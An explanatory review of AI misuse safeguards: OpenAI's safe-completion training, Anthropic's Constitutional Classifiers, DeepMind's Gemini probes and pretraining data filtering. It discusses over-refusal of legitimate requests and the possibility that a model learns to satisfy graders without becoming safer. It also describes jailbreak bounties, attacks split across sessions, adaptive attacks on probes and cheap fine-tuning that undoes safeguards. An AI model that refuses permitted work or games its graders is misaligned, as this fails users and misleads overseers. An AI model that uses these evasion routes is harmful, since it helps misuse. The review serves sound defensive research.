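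A reasoning model labelled each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious, and marked each response safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy. It then rated the safe responses for helpfulness, giving 1 for a bare refusal, 2 for safety advice, 3 for a partial answer or a useful alternative, and 4 for a full answer.

One comparison was between two released models, o3 and gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. These differ in architecture, training data and general ability as well as in safety training. For the other comparison, OpenAI trained two experimental models with a setup similar to that of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model. They had the same architecture, amount of safety training and data outside safety training, so the only intended difference was that one learned to either comply or refuse and the other had safe-completion training.

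| Prompts | Controlled pair: safety | Controlled pair: helpfulness of safe responses | gpt-5-thinking against o3: safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher with safe-completion | Small gain | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of more than 1 point on the 4-point scale | 10 points higher |

The safe responses of gpt-5-thinking were also more helpful than o3's for all three kinds of prompt.

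The controlled pair supports the main claim about dual-use requests, because safety and helpfulness both rose when only the safety training changed. It gives less support to the claim that the method made GPT-5 safer against openly malicious users. On malicious prompts, gpt-5-thinking gained 10 points over o3, but the controlled pair showed no overall gain. Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger models learn the method better, but other improvements in GPT-5 could equally explain the difference.

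In the controlled comparison, the model with safe-completion training was slightly less safe than the one trained to refuse on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Most serious misuse falls into this category, so the result matters more here than the gains on hate. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor. This pattern could arise if a more useful answer offsets a small violation in the reward, although they did not test that explanation.

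OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-main, the faster, non-reasoning version of GPT-5, was significantly safer than GPT-4o on violent and non-violent illicit requests, and attributes the improvement to safe-completion training. It was significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate and sexual exploitation, though OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual exploitation failures to be of low severity.

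Resistance to known jailbreaks barely changed. On jailbroken requests about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking gave safe responses 99.5% of the time, compared with 98.5% for o3, and gpt-5-main did so 93.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for GPT-4o.

### How serious the remaining failures were

A safe-or-unsafe label does not distinguish an overview that reveals slightly too much from a complete set of instructions. Yuan and colleagues therefore had a reasoning model, which did not see OpenAI's policy, rate how harmful each response was based on the severity and likelihood of the possible harm. In both comparisons, it rated the unsafe responses of the model with safe-completion training as less harmful than those of the model trained to refuse. On malicious prompts, it rated fewer of the safe-completion model's failures high in harm and more of them low.

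The design should produce this result because a model trained to comply or refuse tends to answer in full when it misclassifies a harmful request as safe. A model trained to leave out operational detail may still reveal too much, but it is less likely to reveal everything.

However, the share of unsafe responses that are serious can fall without any drop in the number of serious ones. If a model gave 10 unsafe responses, 4 of them serious, and a new version added 10 minor ones, the serious share would fall from 40% to 20%, but there would still be 4 serious failures. To check for this, Yuan and colleagues repeated the analysis as a share of all responses, safe and unsafe, and still found a shift away from serious harm.

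### The biology test

Biology was the hardest case for the old approach, because most high-risk biology questions are dual-use. Yuan and colleagues tested both pairs of models on 620 prompts related to biological risk. To measure over-refusal, they included some harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training raised the helpfulness of safe responses by about 0.5 points on the 4-point scale and left safety unchanged, so it improved the tradeoff without reducing harm.

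Of the released models, gpt-5-thinking was both safer and more helpful than o3. Its unsafe responses were also milder, with 14.7% carrying a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. That difference alone would reduce moderate- and high-risk responses by about two thirds, and the actual reduction was larger because gpt-5-thinking also gave unsafe responses less often. It is unclear how much of the reduction came from the training method, since the controlled pair showed no change in the rate of unsafe responses.

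As a precaution, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and activated safeguards beyond safe-completion training in those fields.

### Human ratings

OpenAI's policy shaped the training, and OpenAI's graders applied the same kind of policy in the main tests, so a model could learn to satisfy those graders without becoming safer by anyone else's standards. To address this, Yuan and colleagues ran a human evaluation on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of responses without seeing the policy or knowing which model wrote each response.

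| Measure | Controlled: refusal training | Controlled: safe-completion | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |
| Average safety score (0 to 3) | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |

The reviewers also preferred safe-completion when asked which response better balanced helping and avoiding harm. They rated responses clearly unsafe 33% less often for the safe-completion model in the controlled pair, and 50% less often for gpt-5-thinking than for o3.

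These ratings are the best evidence that the gains do not depend on OpenAI's own definition of safety. Average safety improved about half as much within the controlled pair as it did between o3 and gpt-5-thinking. The two pairs started from different models, so this ratio isn't a reliable estimate of how much of GPT-5's gain came from the training method.

The reviewers had a strong record on general knowledge work, and Yuan and colleagues describe their judgements as reflecting public perceptions of safety. Such reviewers can recognise instructions for a crime, but it takes a specialist to recognise that one sentence in a paragraph about cell culture would solve a weapon-maker's problem.

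### What the helpfulness scores leave out

Helpfulness increased most on malicious prompts, where it matters least. Part of the gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1 by definition and adding a paragraph of safety advice raises the score to 2 without helping the user do what they asked. The gain still has some value, because the intent grader was cautious and labelled some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious. Some of the users who sent those prompts probably had legitimate reasons to ask.

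The helpfulness average has a more serious problem on dual-use prompts because it includes only responses that the grader marked safe. When o3 answered the fireworks request in full, the technician got exactly what they needed, but the average excludes answers that break the policy. Replacing the full answer with a limited one can raise the score while making the model less useful to the technician.

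Suppose 100 dual-use requests all come from legitimate users, and that full answers score 4 for helpfulness, limited answers 3 and refusals 1. The older model answers 60 requests fully and safely, refuses 10, and gives 30 full answers that the grader marks unsafe. The newer model answers the same 60 fully and gives safe, limited answers to the other 40. Average helpfulness rises from 3.57 to 3.60 when only safe responses are counted, but falls from 3.70 to 3.60 across all 100 requests.

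The human ratings reduce this concern, because reviewers compared every pair of responses, including the unsafe ones, and still found safe-completion more helpful. But Yuan and colleagues combined benign, dual-use and malicious prompts in that result, so better refusals of malicious requests could account for much of the advantage.

The policy change also complicates the comparison. Yuan and colleagues do not say whether the refusal-trained model in the controlled pair learned the old or the new policy on illicit behaviour. If it learned the old one, some of the gain in helpfulness came from permitting more general information rather than from the better training method, and a refusal-trained model might have achieved part of that gain under the new policy.

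### Leaked detail and underserved experts

The main objection to limited answers is that they may still help an attacker. One general answer may be harmless, but an attacker can ask a series of narrower questions and combine the answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers use plausible pretexts to push a model from general discussion towards specifics. Their reward makes each step less likely by penalising actionable detail. However, it scores one response at a time, so it can't account for what a person has collected in other conversations or through other accounts.

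OpenAI now treats harmful workflows built from individually permissible steps as a central problem in cybersecurity. Its threat model for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, includes users who combine such steps across sessions, accounts and products (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). OpenAI responds by monitoring accounts over time, which training on single answers could not replace.

The same tactic can work against a refusal-trained model, since an attacker can break a forbidden request into questions that the model would answer in full. The 2025 experiments graded individual responses, so they do not show which method gives away more harmful information over a long attack.

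Outside researchers cannot easily rerun those experiments, because the controlled pair consists of OpenAI's own experimental models and the prompts come from ChatGPT users. Some have developed related methods. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes steering a model towards explanations and constructive alternatives while preserving the refusal. This should reveal less harmful information than a limited answer would, but it is less useful to a legitimate user whose question had a safe general answer. According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic had already done something similar with Claude 3.7 Sonnet by training it to prefer responses that were both more helpful and within policy.

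Experts lose the most from a limited answer. A general account of why cell cultures fail is useful to a student, but a virologist already knows it and wants to find out why a particular culture failed.

The GPT-6 Astra tests give some idea of how often this happens. OpenAI measures the model's ability in biology with a set of troubleshooting questions that scientists wrote about laboratory protocols they had used. Astra scored 48.4%. The score rose to 63.5% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct to avoid underestimating the model's ability, so Astra lost credit on about 15% of the questions because it declined to answer. On another set, about the stages of creating a biological threat, the same adjustment raised the score from 63.3% to 90%. Withholding answers is usually right for those questions. It is harder to defend for ordinary laboratory troubleshooting, though some of that work involves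 viruses and other sensitive material.

### Safe completions in GPT-6

OpenAI still uses this approach. It says its current models are trained to refuse or safely complete some dual-use requests, and the Astra card groups its main safety tests under the heading "Safe Completions". The card does not repeat the 2025 reward formula, so OpenAI may have changed the details of the training.

Those tests measure the safe completion rate, which is the share of responses and actions that the policy allows. A bare refusal counts as safe, as it did under the equivalent measure for GPT-5. A high rate is therefore evidence of safety, but it does not show that the model gives useful limited answers. OpenAI assesses helpfulness separately by testing how often a model refuses legitimate requests.

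OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra is a Pareto improvement on these two measures, meaning that it gains on one without losing on the other. OpenAI also reports that Astra adds fewer excessive or judgmental caveats than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The results for biology are less clear. The table gives the models' own scores, without separate classifiers, and the best possible score is 1.

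| Biology prompts | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk: safe response | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use: safe response | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Benign: no over-refusal | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, over-refusal fell sharply and safety slipped a little. Astra was then much safer than Sol, but the over-refusal rate doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. All three scores still improved from GPT-5.5 to Astra, so the tradeoff itself seems to have narrowed over the two releases.

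SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found a similar tradeoff in an outside test. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%. Astra therefore let through harmful requests at roughly half the rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, but blocked benign ones at nearly five times the rate. A stricter threshold could produce this result without any improvement in accuracy.

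The test is also poorly suited to judging limited answers. It counts a response as a non-refusal if it substantively answers the question and as a refusal otherwise, so a safe overview and a dangerous protocol could both count as non-refusals. SecureBio itself noted that GPT-5.6 Sol's non-refusals varied in how risky they were.

None of these gains can be attributed to safe-completion training alone, because Astra also had new training against jailbreaks. In a test built from attacks that had worked on earlier models, Astra responded safely to 98.2% of the attacks concerning severe biological risk, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes that difference to the jailbreak training. It also warns that some of the resistance of GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, may come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

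OpenAI has meanwhile gone back to considering who is asking. It trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary that it can switch on in high-risk situations. The model then gives limited answers to a wider range of dual-use biology requests. A similar setting for accounts OpenAI considers high-risk makes the model refuse most dual-use cybersecurity work that it would normally do.

Separate monitors block some dual-use assistance that the model's own training would allow. OpenAI reported that the cybersecurity safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledged that they created friction for benign users. Safe-completion training reduced the number of requests that a model has to refuse completely, but OpenAI still blocks many others with classifiers, which cannot give a limited answer.

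## Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 to 2026

In early 2025, Anthropic published Constitutional Classifiers, a method for training misuse classifiers. The classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Constitutional Classifiers++, a version that uses much less compute, followed in January 2026.

### Training classifiers from a constitution

The constitution lists forbidden and allowed categories of content in ordinary language. The chemical-weapons version that Sharma and colleagues published forbids help with producing the most tightly controlled chemicals or evading export controls. It allows high-school chemistry, explanations of common medicines and advice on storing household chemicals. It also allows many harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money. Other safeguards deal with those subjects, and leaving them out keeps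 the classifier's task narrow.

A model with no safety training writes requests and answers for each category. Anthropic then creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It adds ordinary benign requests and fine-tunes the classifiers on the combined set. When the policy changes, Anthropic has to retrain the classifiers but doesn't have to collect new examples by hand.

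Adding examples from the allowed categories raised the classifiers' robustness to attack by more than 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can use a lower threshold without blocking more of it. Sharma and colleagues also got better results when they started from a model with no safety training. A model already trained to be harmless may continue to treat every discussion of explosives as dangerous, when a classifier needs to distinguish harmful discussions from harmless ones.

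The first system had two classifiers. One read the user's input, and the other read the answer as it appeared and estimated at each token whether the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed the threshold, the system cut the answer off. In 1.17% of cases in a test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the output classifier stopped the answer only after some harmful information had appeared.

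### The prototype and the revised system

Anthropic first tested a prototype that covered all CBRN weapons. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions, and 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to deploy.

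For the revised system, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds, used more training data and built the classifiers from a smaller model. With a CBRN constitution, this system refused about 1.74% of traffic, less than the prototype had, and blocked more of the prompts that participants had written to attack the prototype. The revised system was therefore better at telling harmful content from harmless content, although the participants never had a chance to attack it directly.

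The best-known figures come from classifiers that covered only chemical weapons:

- **Jailbreak success** fell from 86% to 4.4% on a set of synthetic attacks.
- **Refusals** rose by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic reported that the increase was not statistically significant.
- **Computing cost** rose by 23.7%.

Some of the difference between 1.74% and 0.38% presumably comes from the narrower policy. The classifiers also affect people who ask about chemistry more than the average user. In 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT logs, the classifiers blocked 3.4%, about nine times the 0.38% rate for all traffic. The model itself refused another 3.6%.

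Almost all of the classifiers' added computation came from reading prompts. In the sample that Sharma and colleagues used for their estimate, the average input was 19,323 tokens long and the average output 607, so the input classifier processed about 97% of the tokens that the two classifiers read. The main model had to process those input tokens anyway.

### Universal jailbreaks and the public demonstration

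Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and an attacker who gets help with only some of them will probably fail. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a 50-step process in which every step must succeed. If an attacker using an unguarded model has a 95% chance of success at each step, the whole process succeeds with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%.

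For the guarded model, they used the results of their most successful participant. They assumed a 60% chance of a fully detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of one with half the detail, which would lower the chance of completing the step to 50%. The chance of success per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the chance of completing all 50 steps is about two in a million. Real attackers can recover from a failed step by asking again, so the true reduction would be smaller.

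In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers for chemical weapons content. The 339 participants who got past at least one of the eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. No one got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the next two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline.

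The demonstration made attacks easier in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, though it could update them in normal service. Even so, the result showed that a determined group could break the classifiers within a week.

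Anthropic first used the method in a commercial product in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. Those classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

### Judging the whole exchange

Further testing exposed a weakness in using two separate classifiers, each of which processed only half of the conversation. Some dangerous answers look harmless unless they are read alongside the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It processes the request first, then continuously evaluates the answer in the context of that request as the main model generates it.

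Paid testers attacked both designs. Per thousand attempts, they found 0.0187 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older design and 0.0089 in the exchange classifier. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Anthropic had set both designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but on live traffic the exchange classifier refused fewer requests, 0.038% compared with 0.073% for the older design.

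Misuse prevention and helpfulness both improved, but the classifiers required 50% more computation. The older system had used a very small model to process answers, and the exchange classifier used a larger one.

### What a cascade costs

To reduce compute, Anthropic used a cascade like OpenAI's for Safety Reasoner. A smaller classifier screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to the larger classifier.

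The expected cost follows from counting who reads what. Let *c*₁ be the cost of running the first stage on one exchange, *c*₂ the cost of running the second, and *f* the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. Every exchange incurs *c*₁, and a share *f* of them also incurs *c*₂, so the average cost is

*C* = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂.

Harmful requests are so rare that *f* is almost equal to the first stage's false positive rate. In Anthropic's two-stage system, the first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, then 1,000 exchanges use about 333 units in the first stage and 100 in the second, for a total of about 433. Sending every exchange straight to the second stage would use 1,000.

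The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, so the cascade would still use 333 units even if the first stage escalated nothing. Further large savings therefore required a first stage that used much less compute.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the two-stage system used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier alone. By this formula, the cascade accounts for a factor of about 2.3 of that reduction, and the rest came from newer classifier models and more efficient software.

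The larger classifier cannot correct the smaller one's misses, so Anthropic set the smaller one's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of its known attacks. New attacks that a stronger classifier would have caught could still get past the smaller one, and only testing by people trying to evade it can show how often that happens.

### Probes on the model's activations

As the main model processes each token, it computes numbers called activations, which represent the prompt and response so far. A probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results to get a harmfulness score. This takes little extra computation because the main model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the small Gemma 3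 4B as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), tested how much accuracy is lost through this saving by comparing several detectors for requests about biological weapons. A linear probe performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model. Retraining only the main model's final layer did slightly better than a separate classifier that used 25% as much compute as the main model. Using either method as the first stage of a cascade reduced compute more than tenfold with no significant loss of accuracy. Most of the attacks in the test were variations on a fixed set of dangerous questions, and the rest came from people trying to defeat other classifiers, so the study could not show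 how well probes would withstand attacks designed to defeat them.

Anthropic made two changes to how it trained probes for Constitutional Classifiers++. One was to average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd token could not trigger a block.

The other change addresses a problem with the training labels, which describe a whole exchange rather than each point in it. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can begin with the same words, so ordinary training would teach the probe to give that beginning an intermediate score. Anthropic instead gave the most weight to the points that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. The probe could then give a harmless opening a low score, while a high score in a harmless exchange incurred a large penalty. Removing either change made the probe easier to attack at the same refusal rate.

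The finished probe resisted recorded attacks almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, but it flagged more benign scientific requests. If the probe had been used to refuse requests, it would therefore have refused more of scientists' benign requests than the classifier, even if both had the same average refusal rate on everyday conversations.

### Combining the scores

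The final system uses the probe as its first stage and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. In the cost formula, *c*₁ is now close to zero and *f* is 0.055, so 1,000 exchanges take about 55 units instead of 433. This 7.9-fold reduction agrees with the roughly eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

The second stage does not simply overrule the first. The system combines their scores, with positive numbers indicating harm:

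final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Suppose a water-treatment engineer asks how to handle a chlorine leak. The topic is close enough to chemical weapons for the probe to give a score of 2, and the system escalates the exchange. The Haiku classifier recognises routine safety advice and gives −4. The final score is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−4) = −0.7. With a blocking threshold of 0, the engineer gets an answer and never learns of the check. If the classifier had also been suspicious and given a score of 1, the total would have been 1.55 and the system would have blocked the exchange. (The scores and the threshold are invented, but the weights are Anthropic's.)

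Averaging two detectors' scores helps most when the detectors make different mistakes. On the recorded attacks, the Haiku classifier's scores agreed less closely with the probe's than with those of a second separate classifier. Combining the Haiku classifier with the probe prevented more attacks than combining it with the second classifier, and used less compute.

### The four versions compared

Cunningham and colleagues report these results for the four systems. The compute column includes only the safeguards and is scaled so that the previous generation equals 100.

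| Version | Safeguard compute | Live requests refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Vulnerabilities and attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 0.01871 | 13 in 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.00885 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.00878 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.00505 | 1 in 198,000 |

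The clearest gain is the drop in compute. Anthropic's public announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the final system uses roughly 1% of the compute needed to run the main model. This fits the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%.

The evidence on robustness is weaker because the testers found so few vulnerabilities. They found one in 198,000 attempts on the final version, where the previous generation's rate would have produced between three and four, and chance could easily explain that difference. The evidence is better for the three exchange-based systems together, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, where the old rate would have produced about 19. But Anthropic also changed some of the questions and rewards between rounds, so even this comparison is not exact. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks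 for the two-stage version, but only with substantial effort.

### Checking the fall from 0.38% to 0.05%

Anthropic's announcement says that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The previous generation's rate in the table is 0.073%, which would make the fall much smaller. The three figures measure different things:

| Figure | System | What it counts | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
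| 0.38% | Revised system of early 2025, chemical weapons only | Refusals added to those the model already made | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations |
| 0.073% | Previous generation, as rebuilt for the ++ comparison | All requests the classifiers refused | First week of live use |
| 0.050% | Final ++ system | All requests the classifiers flagged | Claude Sonnet 4.5, December 2025 |

The 0.38% figure is a poor baseline because it rests on about 19 conversations and counts conversations rather than requests. If conversations averaged five requests and each request had an independent 0.073% chance of being blocked, about 0.36% of conversations would contain a block. The difference in units could account for much of the apparent improvement. The difference in policy makes the improvement look smaller, since the later classifiers were trained on a constitution covering all CBRN weapons and had more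 to block.

The closest comparison is between block rates of 0.073% and 0.050%, a fall of about 32%. In 10 million requests, blocks would drop from 7,300 to 5,000, whereas the headline figures imply a drop from 38,000 to 5,000. The comparison is still imperfect because the two systems saw different traffic and the final system ran in a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers judged live traffic without blocking anything.

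When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said that false positives had fallen tenfold since it first described the classifiers and by half since Claude Opus 4. A tenth of 0.38% is 0.038%, and half of 0.073% is about 0.037%. Both are very close to the exchange classifier's rate, so Anthropic had probably achieved the whole reduction before it added the probe.

The final version refused more than the two versions before it. Its refusal rate was 0.050%, almost 40% higher than the two-stage cascade's 0.036%. The different traffic may explain some of this increase. If the figures are taken at face value, the last step increased refusals but cut computing power eightfold and perhaps improved robustness somewhat. The final version still did better than the previous generation on all three measures.

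Anthropic's announcement also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts every flagged request, including any harmful ones, so the true false positive rate is at most about 0.05%. The figure applies to this system at this threshold, and Anthropic later set the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 with a larger safety margin.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind independently reached a design similar to that of Anthropic's production system. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Harmful requests are harder to distinguish from legitimate ones in this field because they closely resemble defensive security work and, to some extent, ordinary programming. The results informed the probes that Google now uses in its public Gemini products.

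Long prompts caused the most trouble. The test included prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them harmless code. Training on such prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the researchers looked for a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. The table gives the error rates of four probes and of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as the classifier.

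| Classifier | Ordinary coding requests blocked | Benign security questions blocked | Long benign prompts blocked | Attacks in long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe averaging the whole prompt | 1.05% | 11.41% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Probe with a learned weighted average | 0.3% | 10.07% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 1.88% | 17.45% | 43.97% | 0.0% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring run of 10 tokens | 0.7% | 6.71% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
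| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 0.7% | 6.06% |

The first two probes missed most attacks because a short harmful request hardly changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The third looked for the most suspicious tokens and caught every attack, but it also blocked 44% of the benign prompts, because a prompt that long nearly always contains something suspicious. Looking for a suspicious run of tokens largely solved both problems, so changing the probe's design alone made it better at telling attacks from benign prompts.

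Kramár and colleagues then combined this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Unlike in Anthropic's cascade, the probe can also block a request by itself if its score is high enough, so only uncertain cases go to Flash. The cascade had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

DeepMind's probe was weaker against attackers who adapt. It missed 42% of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks, twice as many as Flash did, although Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are harder to manipulate than its answers. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

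Their choice of threshold also favored ordinary users over people asking about security. The overall score weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a security question. Those weights make sense for a product that mostly serves people with no interest in hacking, and they help explain why the chosen probe blocked 0.7% of ordinary coding requests but nearly 7% of legitimate security questions.

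## Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

The classifiers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind block answers that the main model can give. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. If the developer removes hazardous documents before this stage, a successful jailbreak can extract little dangerous knowledge. The developer could then let the model answer more questions close to the dangerous subject, because an occasional mistake would do less harm.

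Filtering training data can also make a model less helpful in ways that refusal rates don't measure. A virologist who asks about removed material may get a poor answer instead of a refusal. To judge the method, researchers therefore have to measure how much the model still knows about neighbouring subjects.

### Filtering out documents about biological threats

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained a set of language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The models learned from 500 billion tokens of web text and then from 50 billion more, half of them from specialised sources such as scientific papers. The main difference between the models was the filter, which had up to two stages:

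1. **A keyword search** looks for 6,178 terms that another model extracted from papers related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the training data. About 8.4% of the web documents had two or more.
2. **A small classifier** reads the flagged documents and removes those that it scores above a threshold.

The two stages form a cascade like Anthropic's. Building and running the full filter added 0.83% to the computing power needed for training, and the developer has to do this only once.

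The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search flagged. In a test, the search caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Roughly a third of the test documents were hazardous, a much larger share than in ordinary web text, so most of what the search removed from the real training data was probably harmless. The classifier would have removed only 0.94% of the web documents at a 50% threshold.

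O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. The questions are harmless but stand in for more dangerous knowledge. The researchers excluded 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other models could answer them from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

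| Filter | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU (broad academic exam) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

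The filtered models did little better than guessing when the options were hidden. When the options were shown, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, perhaps because some questions still contained clues. General ability barely changed. The higher averages in the last two rows come mostly from one reading test, so they are weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

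### Resistance to later training

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining. The models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. Training on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not give them hazardous knowledge. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text.

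Running 10,000 steps costs little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the safeguard takes less than $100 of computing time, assuming the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to obtain, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Obtaining text is less of an obstacle when the removed material is already public and easy to collect.

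### Anthropic's filter for weapons material

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on knowledge of CBRN weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored every document with a small classifier trained from a constitution and removed those that scored above a threshold. They then compared models trained on the filtered data with models trained on the same number of unfiltered documents.

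Filtering reduced accuracy on the hazardous WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because the model's advantage over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. The filtered model did not get significantly worse at prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or harmless chemistry and biology. However, the unfiltered model scored so low on the hazardous questions that the experiment could not show how well the filter would work on a more capable model. Stricter thresholds mainly reduced performance in chemistry and biology.

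The experiment also showed how hard it is to choose a filter in advance. A classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate on artificial test documents. But when the researchers used it to recheck the small classifier's decisions, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than one trained with no filter. They suspect that real training documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

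### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

A filter misses some hazardous documents, and the model learns from them as it would from any others. Selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Data Filtering*, is designed to tolerate these mistakes. It keeps all the documents but controls where the model stores what it learns:

1. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the hazardous subject.
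2. Documents labelled as hazardous change only the reserved parameters.
3. For some of the documents labelled as harmless, the developer switches the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
4. All other documents, including any hazardous ones that the labels missed, train the whole network as usual.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

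The method can still work when some hazardous documents are left unlabelled, because the reserved part of the network soon specialises in the hazardous subject, and unlabelled documents on that subject then mostly change that part. In one test, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, and the rest of the network learned only as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would learn from about 965,000 tokens.

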